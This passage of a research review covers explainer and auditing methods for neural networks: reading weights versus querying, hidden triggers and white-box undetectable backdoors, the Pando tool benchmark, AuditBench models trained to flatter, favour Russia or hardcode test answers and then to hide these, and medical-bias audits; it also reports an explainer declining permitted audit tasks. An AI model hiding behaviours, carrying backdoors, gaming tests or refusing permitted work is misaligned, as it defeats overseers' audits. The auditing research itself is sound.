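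With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null networks, although the rule for counting false alarms covers only two possible relationships. Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run in null networks. These were real but small wiggles in the networks, and Astra gave their sizes correctly.

Comparing the last two columns shows whether the weights add anything once Astra can compute. Six combinations, including those with the null networks, have results in both columns, and in all six the surrogates' R² was the same to two decimal places. The strength ratios differ by a few hundredths. Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information explains this pattern. A calculator makes both the weights and the predictions usable, and for these networks the predictions were enough.

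### How reading without a calculator goes wrong

In the replies that failed, Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the numerical sweep it had planned. One prediction takes 336 multiplications in the 353-weight network and 3,360 in the 3,457-weight one, and a sweep needs many predictions. Astra instead calculated the network's slope at a single midpoint, for a 60-year-old with every laboratory value at 5, and used that slope as its surrogate. It calculated the slope correctly, but the slope at one point can be a poor approximation of how the network behaves at other inputs.

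In the planted interaction, for example, the formula rises by 0.4 per unit of l5 when l5 and l8 are both 5. Extending that slope to l5 = 10 predicts an increase of 2.0, but the real increase is only 0.4 because σ soon levels off. A straight-line surrogate also gives l5 the same effect whatever l8 is, so its interaction strength is exactly zero, like the lowest ratio in the table. Extending the slopes also created effects absent from the simulated data, at up to seven of the 65 places where Liu and Yang looked for them.

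In Ahmed's experiment, Opus 5.5 filled such gaps with class names from a familiar dataset, while Astra filled them by extending a correct calculation too far.

On the smallest networks, Astra does seem to have read the function that the weights compute. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Astra found the same relationships as before, with strengths of 2.44 (previously 2.35) in one network and 1.71 (previously 1.72) in the other. This is stronger evidence than Kundu's similar check, because Astra had to work out the size of an effect, not just name a task. However, it covers only two networks, both in the size range where reading the weights works.

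### When the explainer declines to answer

Astra declined 17 of 21 runs in its first attempts at two other tasks, where the only system instruction was "Answer the user's request". In the *audit*, it had to find groups of patients whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied. In the *repair*, it had to edit the weights to correct the predicted risk for such a group.

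It had two mathematical reasons. The prompt didn't specify what to compare the patient with, and what the patient's other characteristics "imply" depends on that comparison. Also, a tanh network's output changes smoothly with age, so nobody can edit the network to change its output only for patients over 65. Liu and Yang accept both arguments but point out that these address a different question from the one in the prompt.

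They then wrote a longer instruction and left the prompts unchanged. They told Astra that there was nobody to ask, and that it should pick the most defensible option wherever the request left something open and give the closest approximation if an exact answer was impossible. Astra did not decline any of the next 24 audit and repair runs. Anyone evaluating Astra with only the first instruction could easily have mistaken unwillingness for inability.

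The longer instruction didn't make Astra better at finding planted relationships without tools. At 3,457 weights, it recovered four of six under either instruction. But its surrogates for null networks improved, with R² ranging from −0.54 to 0.88 under the shorter instruction and from 0.84 to 0.90 under the longer one. A negative R² means the surrogate did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

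### Finding a group of patients whose deaths went unrecorded

For the audit, Liu and Yang imitated a problem in hospital records. If families take dying patients home, the hospital may never record the deaths. They lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, and trained a 209-weight network on the altered records. The network's log-odds for these women were 1.60 too low, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 17%. A second network, trained on correct records, served as a control.

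Astra's answer counted as correct if it gave the right direction and at least half the size of the error, and if its group of patients had a *Jaccard index* of at least 0.5 with the real group. The Jaccard index is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either.

| Access | Instruction | Found the group | False alarms on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | Short | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
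| Weights in the prompt, comparison specified | Short | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Weights in the prompt | Long | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights in the prompt, comparison specified | Long | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Calculator with weights | Long | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Calculator with predictions only | Long | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost perfectly, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.995 in all six runs. Without it, the two successful runs under the long instruction with no specified comparison put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and so missed nearly half of the affected women. Specifying the comparison in the prompt made the results worse, because every run on the control that gave an answer then reported a problem in patients with a very low laboratory value, where the network departs slightly from a simple sum of effects.

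Repairing the network is the one task that can't be done without the weights, and Astra was worst at it. When it had to find the group without tools and then correct it, it chose the wrong group in all three runs. When told to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave all other patients unchanged, it added 0.8 to every patient. This minimises the largest error, because women just above and just below 65 must get nearly the same output, so some patient will always be wrong by about 0.8 or more. With the calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 and shifted other patients by 0.2 on average.

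A short script did slightly better at this repair, in 0.2 seconds. Another script, using only predictions, found the affected group in under a second, although it also put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that script's search knowing what kind of group they had planted, and the script used a set of artificial patients that Astra had generated in its own runs. A third script, which searched with a regression tree, missed the group.

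### Other GPT models

Liu and Yang also tested four other GPT models. On the 105-weight networks without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol did as well as Astra, with an R² of at least 0.96 on all three networks. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each missed one of the three relationships. The older GPT-5.6 Sol found all three but wrote much less accurate surrogates for some.

The calculator nearly eliminated these differences in the reading task. The three GPT-6 models other than Astra described the interaction in the 3,457- and 38,401-weight networks with strength ratios of 0.89 to 1.13, though Luna needed about twice as many calls to the calculator. The models still differed on the audit, where the two Sol models put the age limit at 70 and Luna missed the group. In the reading task, the explainer can vary each input in turn and report what happens. In an audit, even with a calculator, the explainer must also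 choose a comparison and which groups to check. With only one run per test, the ranking of these models is uncertain.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Liu and Yang conclude in their title that computation matters and weight access does not. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, so any single cell of their table is weak evidence. Together, the 12 runs that recovered a planted relationship from predictions alone suggest a rate of at least 76%, and the close match between the strength ratios also supports the result. It is more doubtful whether the result applies to other kinds of network and access.

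These networks are almost ideal for an explainer that can only query them. They have 20 inputs, which make 190 pairs, so a program can test every pair for an interaction, whereas a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs and about 4.7 million pairs. The networks are also smooth, so testing a few values of an input reveals most of its effect. The planted relationships affect many patients, with l3 above 6 in 40% of them and l5 and l8 both above 5 in a quarter. The calculator returned log-odds and put no limit on the number of patients per call. In theory, weights should add least under these conditions. Liu and Yang's later study of stroke models used real patients instead of simulated ones, but it still allowed unrestricted queries and tested access to the weights on only two networks.

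The experiment also didn't test explainers that had no tools and only a fixed list of the network's predictions. Doda and colleagues tested explainers under those conditions, and printed tree rules helped them a great deal. The calculator results don't contradict this, since Doda and colleagues' explainers could neither ask for more examples nor run the model.

Limiting queries might restore the advantage of seeing the weights. Liu and Yang cite Nusrat and Nusrat's radiotherapy study as an example, but its published results don't support their claim that limited testing did worse than reading the weights. Testing found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold faster than reading did, and each found a different one of the three hidden triggers.

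### A trigger that one input in a million sets off

Rare behaviour is where weights should have the clearest advantage over queries. Imagine a network that predicts a patient's risk from 20 yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patients. Someone has added a hidden unit that responds to just one of them:

u = max(0, number of inputs that match a secret pattern − 19)

The unit's output, u, is 1 if all 20 inputs match and 0 otherwise. The network then subtracts 10 × u from the log-odds, so this one patient appears to be in no danger.

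If a fraction ε of inputs set off a trigger, m random queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. When one input in a million sets it off, 10,000 queries have only a 1% chance of finding it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives a bound of about ln(1/η)/ε queries to find it with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance, that is about three million queries.

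Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help here, because a patient who matches 19 inputs gets the same output as one who matches none. Srivastava proves more generally that if a trigger's inputs are scattered as if by a random function, the probability that m queries include one is at most m × ε, however the auditor chooses them.

By contrast, the weights reveal the trigger. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 for every input that must be "yes" and −1 for every input that must be "no". If the pattern contains eight yeses, the bias is −7. A reader who notices this unit can write down the patient that matches the trigger without querying the model.

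A program could quickly run all 1,048,576 possible patients through such a small network. But with 40 inputs, there are more than a trillion possible patients, while the unit has only 20 more weights to read.

A surrogate that leaves out the trigger is right about all but one patient in a million. A test on 5,000 random inputs, the number that Liu and Yang used, would have a 99.5% chance of not including the trigger. An explanation that revealed the trigger would therefore almost always get the same score on the usual measures as one that missed it, even though an auditor would much prefer the first.

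### Rare behaviour in real networks

A network that learns a trigger in training is unlikely to store it so neatly. The hidden triggers in Nusrat and Nusrat's networks covered about one in 400 randomly drawn requests, far more than one in a million, and were still hard to read from the weights. Training had produced messy versions of the triggers. One network's trigger worked almost only when none of the jawbone lay inside the target area, a condition nobody had planted. The simple statistics that exposed the other flaws found none of the triggers.

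Programs can extract information about rare behaviour from a network's internals when reading those internals fails. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. In some tests, its estimates of the average output beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100. For rare events, the advantage grew as the events became rarer. The method needs both the weights and computation, a combination that the contrast in Liu and Yang's title leaves out. So far, the method works for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

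Some evidence also comes from trained networks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small language models produce particular words, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these words even once. Two kinds of method did better. One used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the word, and the other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The search gave better estimates overall, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest words it often found no examples and put the probability at zero. Methods based on internal activity avoided this problem. All of these methods need someone to name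 the behaviour first, and an estimated probability doesn't identify which inputs an auditor should worry about.

Someone who deliberately builds a trigger into a model can also hide it from anyone who reads the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor *white-box undetectable* if no efficient program can tell the altered model from a normal one, even with a complete description of both. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the original proof covers one kind of model and assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model is easier, and the 2022 paper proves it is possible for any kind of model.

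## Language models as the target: planted rules and hidden behaviours

Liu and Yang's largest network had 38,401 weights, while Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has more than two billion. Printing them all would take over five billion tokens at the number of tokens per weight in Kundu's prompts. An explainer of a language model therefore usually receives a summary that an interpretability tool computes from the model's internals.

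The best tool raised simulation accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% in the most tightly controlled test of these summaries, but most tools made no clear difference. When AI agents investigated language models more freely, new ways of prompting the target model helped more than tools for inspecting its internals.

### What the tools report

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A series of layers then transforms these numbers, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the model has to answer yes or no, its answer depends on

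Δ = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

Zhong and colleagues tested several kinds of tool on models of this sort:

- *Gradient attribution* calculates how strongly Δ would respond to a small change in each token's embedding. Adding up the results for the tokens that make up an input field, such as a car's price, gives one score per field.
- *Relevance patching* also gives one score per field, but it uses modified rules to trace the output back through the layers. *RelP* (2025) introduced it as an estimate of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input and measure the effect. In tests on eight language models, including Gemma 2 2B, it generally came closer than an earlier estimate called attribution patching.
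- The *logit lens* takes the step that turns the last layer's activity into logits and applies it to an earlier layer. The result is a list of the tokens that the earlier layer already favours.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into features, each with a short description in words. The explainer sees the most relevant features.
- *Circuit tracing* links such features into a graph that runs from the input tokens to the output, with a strength for each link. Zhong and colleagues had to cut these graphs to about 200,000 tokens to fit them into a prompt.

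One target model recommends used cars and rejects new ones. For a used 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score (7.85), followed by its price (6.82) and year (4.80). Colour scored lowest, at 0.91. The logit lens mainly showed that "yes" was already emerging as the answer by layer 12 of 26, which doesn't help an explainer that can see the answer. The SAE features included one for "code structure and related programming concepts" and one for artistic and cultural expressions.

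### When asking would have done as well

Suppose an auditor uses a tool on this model and correctly concludes that the model recommends only used cars. If the model would have stated the same rule when asked, the auditor didn't need the tool. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. It can affect any experiment in which the auditor can both question the model and look inside it. This is why their theoretical limit counts only what internals add beyond the samples and the model's own explanation.

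Their benchmark, Pando, controls for this by fixing in advance how well each target model explains itself. Zhong and colleagues wrote three scenarios, in which a model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each scenario has ten input fields, five numeric and five binary. For each model, they drew a random decision tree using one to four of the fields, then trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions. They kept only copies that got more than 95% of new cases right. They trained the tree into the model because a tool might have succeeded just by picking up the text of the rule if it had been in the prompt.

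They trained three versions:

- The first learned only to answer yes or no.
- The second also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- The third learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from another tree that shares no fields with the real one.

With 20 models for every combination of scenario, version and tree depth, this made 720 target models.

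The explainer, GPT-5.1, saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the target model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs, and wrote a rule in words. The simulator, GPT-4.1, applied the rule to 90 other inputs. To test how well simply asking the target model works, Zhong and colleagues made it start its reply with its answer and the word "because", then gave GPT-5.1 the next ten tokens in place of a tool's output.

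### What the tools added to ten samples

The table gives simulation accuracy as a percentage, averaged over 240 models per column.

| Added to the ten samples | Model gives no explanation | Model explains faithfully | Model explains misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
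| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search over trees, with no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The margins of error are about two points. Only relevance patching and gradient attribution consistently scored above the baseline of samples alone. The other tools were mostly within a point of it, and circuit tracing scored about two points below it in two of the three columns.

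When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked better than any tool, but 18% of predictions were still wrong, probably because each explanation covers only one path through the tree and stops after ten tokens. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and GPT-5.1 named fields from them more often than expected by chance, a problem relevance patching did not have.

GPT-5.1 received either an explanation or a tool's output, never both. The table therefore shows that asking an honest model can replace the tools, but not whether adding relevance patching's output to a faithful explanation would have helped.

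Relevance patching was much better at revealing which fields a model used than at improving predictions. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of named fields that are really in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that GPT-5.1 named. These are the results for models that gave no explanation:

| Fields in the tree | Accuracy, samples only | Accuracy, relevance patching | F1, samples only | F1, relevance patching |
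|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

With four fields, the F1 score rose by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than four, as theory predicts for a signal that points to fields but doesn't give their thresholds. Copying the answer of the most similar car, film or request among the ten samples was right 59.0% of the time on these trees, nearly as often as GPT-5.1 with relevance patching.

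With only three samples, relevance patching was about ten points ahead of the samples alone. Its lead shrank as Zhong and colleagues raised the number to 50, as expected. The lead also depended on the style of the training text. For car models that gave no explanation, it was 6.3 points when the training examples came in about 1,000 different wordings and 2.2 points when they all used the same sentence pattern.

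### How much the samples already contained

The last row of the first table suggests that GPT-5.1 didn't get everything it could from the ten samples. The program in that row drew 200,000 random trees, threw out any that contradicted one of the ten answers, and let the rest vote on each new input. It reached 77.1% without access to internals, a gain almost half as large as the one from relevance patching. On the models with misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching.

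The search had an unfair advantage, because it only considered trees with one to four levels and took its candidate thresholds from the test inputs, whereas GPT-5.1's prompt didn't mention trees. The comparison still changes what the 79.7% means, because relevance patching clearly improved on GPT-5.1's use of the samples but had a smaller lead over a better use of them.

Letting the explainer query the target model freely would probably have reduced the lead further. The explainer could change a car's colour, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues used this method to decide which fields mattered to each model, so the answer key for the F1 scores comes from queries alone. They gave each field 10,000 random values and counted it as relevant if the answer changed in more than 1% of cases. They name adaptive querying as a next step for the benchmark.

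### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues looked directly at the tools' scores to find out whether the tools had provided no good information or GPT-5.1 had failed to use it. For 80 car models that gave no explanation, they calculated a score for each of the five binary fields, then split the variation in these scores into parts.

Suppose a tool always gives "condition" a score of 10 and "colour" a score of 2, whatever the model's rule. Field identity then explains all of the variation in scores, and the scores can't help anyone find the rule. A useful tool gives "colour" a higher score in models that use colour than in models that don't. The table shows the share of variation that field identity explains, then how much more the field's value (such as black or white) explains, and then how much more the field's presence in the rule explains.

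| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE, favouring rarely active features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores comes from whether the rule uses the field. The logit lens scores depend mostly on which field is being scored. The logit lens picks up the price-related activity inside a model that is given a car's price, whether or not the price affects the model's decision.

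In a second test, Zhong and colleagues measured how often each of the ten fields scored higher in a model that uses it than in a model that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.50. Relevance patching averaged 0.90 and gradient attribution 0.85, while the logit lens and the SAE methods averaged 0.50 or 0.51. For colour, the logit lens got only 0.22, because it tended to give colour a lower score in models that use it.

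So the explainer wasn't to blame for the logit lens's poor results. The case against SAEs is weaker, because their scores came from counting how often the features' descriptions mentioned a field. A feature that responds to a car's condition but has a poor description would have scored zero. The descriptions of the features ranked by gradient hardly ever mentioned any of the ten fields. That is an obstacle for an explainer that reads descriptions, but the features themselves may still contain information about the rule.

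The SAE features may also have failed to help because the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, and learning a tree might have changed the model's internal activity. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training of some models to keep them closer to the original. The SAE features still gave about the same accuracy as the samples alone.

### Damaged models and noisy scores

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suspected that the training had damaged the models in other ways. A *model organism* is a language model that researchers train to have a known rule or flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These models achieved 86% of the original Gemma's score on a test of general chat, but they often produced nothing when asked to explain a decision.

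Wang and colleagues retrained Gemma on the same 80 trees using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which damaged the models less. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality improved, the more the logit lens tended to help in recovering its rule. No other tool showed an equally robust link. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor results in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models.

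Pando also reports five runs of the explainer with relevance patching on the same model. For a rule that used only the car's year, the explainer found the rule every time. For a rule that used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, it wrote a different rule on nearly every run, with accuracies from 47% to 87%, and none was right. The rule that scored 87% used the price, which isn't in the planted rule, and left out horsepower. Pando's averages over 240 models smooth out much of this randomness, but the score for a single model is unreliable.

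### An automated search for better tools

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code try to beat relevance patching. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, which cost about $600. The best variant reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and was 1.4 points ahead on the other scenarios. These gains are mostly within the margins of error.

Most of the helpful changes affected how GPT-5.1 used the scores. In one, a program took the highest-scoring fields and searched for thresholds that fitted the samples. Others used a prompt instructing GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other ideas, including ones based on SAE features and attention weights, and found no new source of information inside the models.

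### Searching for hidden behaviours

A Pando rule can only involve ten named fields, so the explainer knows what kind of answer to look for. An auditor of a real language model has no such list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden behaviours that an auditor would have to discover without one.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and one writes code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected answers. For each behaviour, some models learned from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

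Many of these models readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. The milder method trained a model on replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger one also penalised replies that did. With 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 target models. The stronger method originally had a bug that made some models add invented user messages to their replies. The researchers fixed it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The results here come from the repeated experiments.

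The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in each test it had at most one other tool, which it could use freely. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target model and tool got 16 runs.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target model without looking inside it:

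- *Prefilling* forces the target model to start its reply with words that the agent chooses.
- *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own.
- *Text completion* makes it continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation.

These tools did not change the success rate on their own, but they worked much better with a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

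| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

*Steering* is a white-box method that adds a fixed pattern, here one associated with honesty, to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other white-box tools were the logit lens, SAE features, a second kind of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity.

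The white-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of target model. For models that had learned from documents and then had the milder training against confessing, success averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training, success was about 34% with or without the tools. For models given the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average. SAE features and the logit lens helped little with any kind of model, which matches their results in Pando.

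The success of the prompting tools also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. That training included thousands of texts describing the model's own behaviour, so the text-completion prompts may simply have led the model to reproduce some of that material. A model that had picked up a flaw by accident would be unlikely to have such documents in its training data. On the models that were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

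### Evidence that agents don't use

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about specific laws that regulate AI. When the agent chatted with a model that had learned this from documents, it found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. With SAE features it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Prefilling and text completion, each with a helper, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Comparing the SAE only with ordinary chat would therefore make the white-box tool look like a clear success and run into the problem that Pando controls for.

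No white-box tool helped with another behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. User sampling with a helper exposed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. When the model wrote messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

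Sheshadri and colleagues also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the tools' outputs in a single prompt and asked for its guesses. Some tools did well in this test but failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In other runs, the tool's output was misleading. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Relevant evidence also doesn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE output included a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger agent might have followed this up.

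### Fixed samples and free investigation

Pando tests whether a tool's output gives an explainer useful information beyond the ten sample answers it already has. Every explainer gets the same samples and prompt, so a difference in scores must come from the tool or from chance. AuditBench instead tests whether a tool helps an investigator agent that can already question the model. Its scores also depend on how the agent spends its effort, so a poor result could mean that the tool's output is uninformative or that the agent never looked at it.

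Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of queries, which makes it hard to isolate what a tool contributes. This is a fair criticism if the goal is to understand the tools. But unlimited queries are more realistic, because an auditor who has a model's weights can run it as often as the budget allows. A tool that saves seven queries in a ten-sample test may help very little when the auditor can easily run another thousand.

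AuditBench includes neither relevance patching nor gradient attribution, so the best tool in Pando has not had this second kind of test. It isn't obvious how either method would apply. Both need an output to explain, such as "yes" rather than "no", and an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no particular output to choose. The auditor would also need the right input, since a score for each word in a question about cooking won't reveal a bias that appears only in questions about AI laws.

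### Three medical biases

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in October 2026, using medical questions. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases:

- If the patient is Asian, the model prefers low doses and milder medication.
- If the patient is a woman, it diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is young, it recommends aggressive treatment.

The audit covered 163 models that had reliably learned their bias. The auditor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, first saw ten of the target model's answers, including three to cases that triggered the bias. It then had up to 15 turns to ask its own questions and could write new medical cases. Each use of a white-box tool used up two turns. Another language model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

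Wang and colleagues chose cases so that the target model was about equally accurate whether or not a case triggered its bias. If the model had got every triggering case wrong and every other case right, the auditor could have found the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. They could balance accuracy this way because a biased answer is sometimes correct, for example when a young patient does need aggressive treatment.

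Without white-box tools, the auditor did best on race and worst on age, in line with how often the models' reasoning revealed the bias. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on answers, so the written reasoning came from the original Llama. When a model gave a biased answer, its reasoning explicitly relied on the patient's race in 79% of cases, on gender in 44% and on age in 9%.

The three white-box tools were honesty steering, SAE features and the *Jacobian lens*, which resembles the logit lens but first adjusts an earlier layer's activity for the average effect of the layers that follow. All three helped the auditor with the race bias, where it was already doing well, but none solved the age bias, where it most needed help. Steering lowered the score on the age bias by 0.21 points.

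The transcripts show how tools can help or mislead. One model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and mentioned in its reasoning that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. The Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor scored 4.44 with this list, when it identified the problem as underdosing, and 3.44 without it, when it described only dangerous departures from standard care. The model's reasoning had already mentioned the patient's origin, and the lens helped the auditor see that the error was too low a dose.

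Steering had the opposite effect for a model with the age bias. One of the ten cases involved a patient taking valproic acid, and the steered reply wrongly referred to lithium. The auditor suspected that the model had learned to prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder and spent one entire audit on that theory. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1.00, and it never tested the effect of the patient's age.

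It could have done so in two turns, by asking about the same case at two different ages. Auditors without white-box tools used an average of only 3.4 of their 15 turns.

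## Describing single neurons and features from weights or from examples

The SAE features in Pando and AuditBench came with short descriptions. A language model usually writes such descriptions from texts that activate the feature, but it can also use the feature's weights. In tests on single neurons and features, descriptions based on activating texts better explain what activates a feature, while those based on output weights usually better explain what it causes. Descriptions that draw on both tend to do best.

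### Explaining a neuron from the texts that activate it

A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, for every token the model reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned these numbers into descriptions in three steps:

1. *Explain.* They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 50,000 texts. GPT-4 saw the 20 texts that activated a neuron most, with the activation for each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
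2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation for each token.
3. *Score.* The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the next election year" are 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator given only the description "elections" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, so the description scores well although it leaves out the weaker response to "year".

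Most real scores were far lower. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average of 0.147 in layer 10, even though the test texts included some that activated the neurons strongly. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover.

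Even high-scoring explanations can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring explanations and found that only 64% of the texts matching an explanation activated the neuron, and half of the texts that activated it didn't match the explanation. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their explanations.

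The method was not designed to find such effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in both cases.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

A neuron's weights contain some information about its effects. When the neuron activates, the model multiplies the neuron's output weights, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to its internal activity. The model also stores a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. To calculate a token's logit, it multiplies the token's list by the final internal activity, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

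*Vocabulary projection* does the same calculation with the neuron's output weights in place of the activity:

score of token t = v · u_t

Here v is the list of output weights (after the model's usual rescaling) and u_t is the list for token t. The neuron promotes tokens with high scores and suppresses tokens with very negative ones. A language model then reads the top and bottom of the ranking and describes the common theme.

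In an invented example that leaves out the rescaling, a model has a vocabulary of four words and uses lists of two numbers. The neuron's output weights are (0.8, −0.1).

| Word | Its list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| year | (2, 0) | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.6 |
| day | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.5 |
| soup | (−1, −2) | 0.8 × (−1) − 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6 |
| election | (−1, 2) | 0.8 × (−1) − 0.1 × 2 = −1.0 |

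If all four words started with a probability of 25%, an activation of 1 would raise "year" to 48% and "day" to 43%, and lower "soup" to 5% and "election" to 4%. A language model would probably summarise this as "promotes units of time".

The projection doesn't show when the neuron activates. To find that, one can multiply the neuron's input weights by each word's list. If the input weights are (−0.5, 1), "election" scores 2.5, "day" 0, "year" −1 and "soup" −1.5. The neuron therefore activates on "election" and promotes "year" and "day", as in "election year" and "election day".

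Both calculations leave out the rest of the network. Later layers can change what a neuron adds, and earlier layers can activate it in ways that don't depend on any single word. Bills and colleagues experimented with weight-based explanations in 2023. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) note that predicting the next token from GPT-2's neurons generally fell short of the baseline, and suspect this was because the neurons mixed too many concepts.

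### Scores for causes and effects

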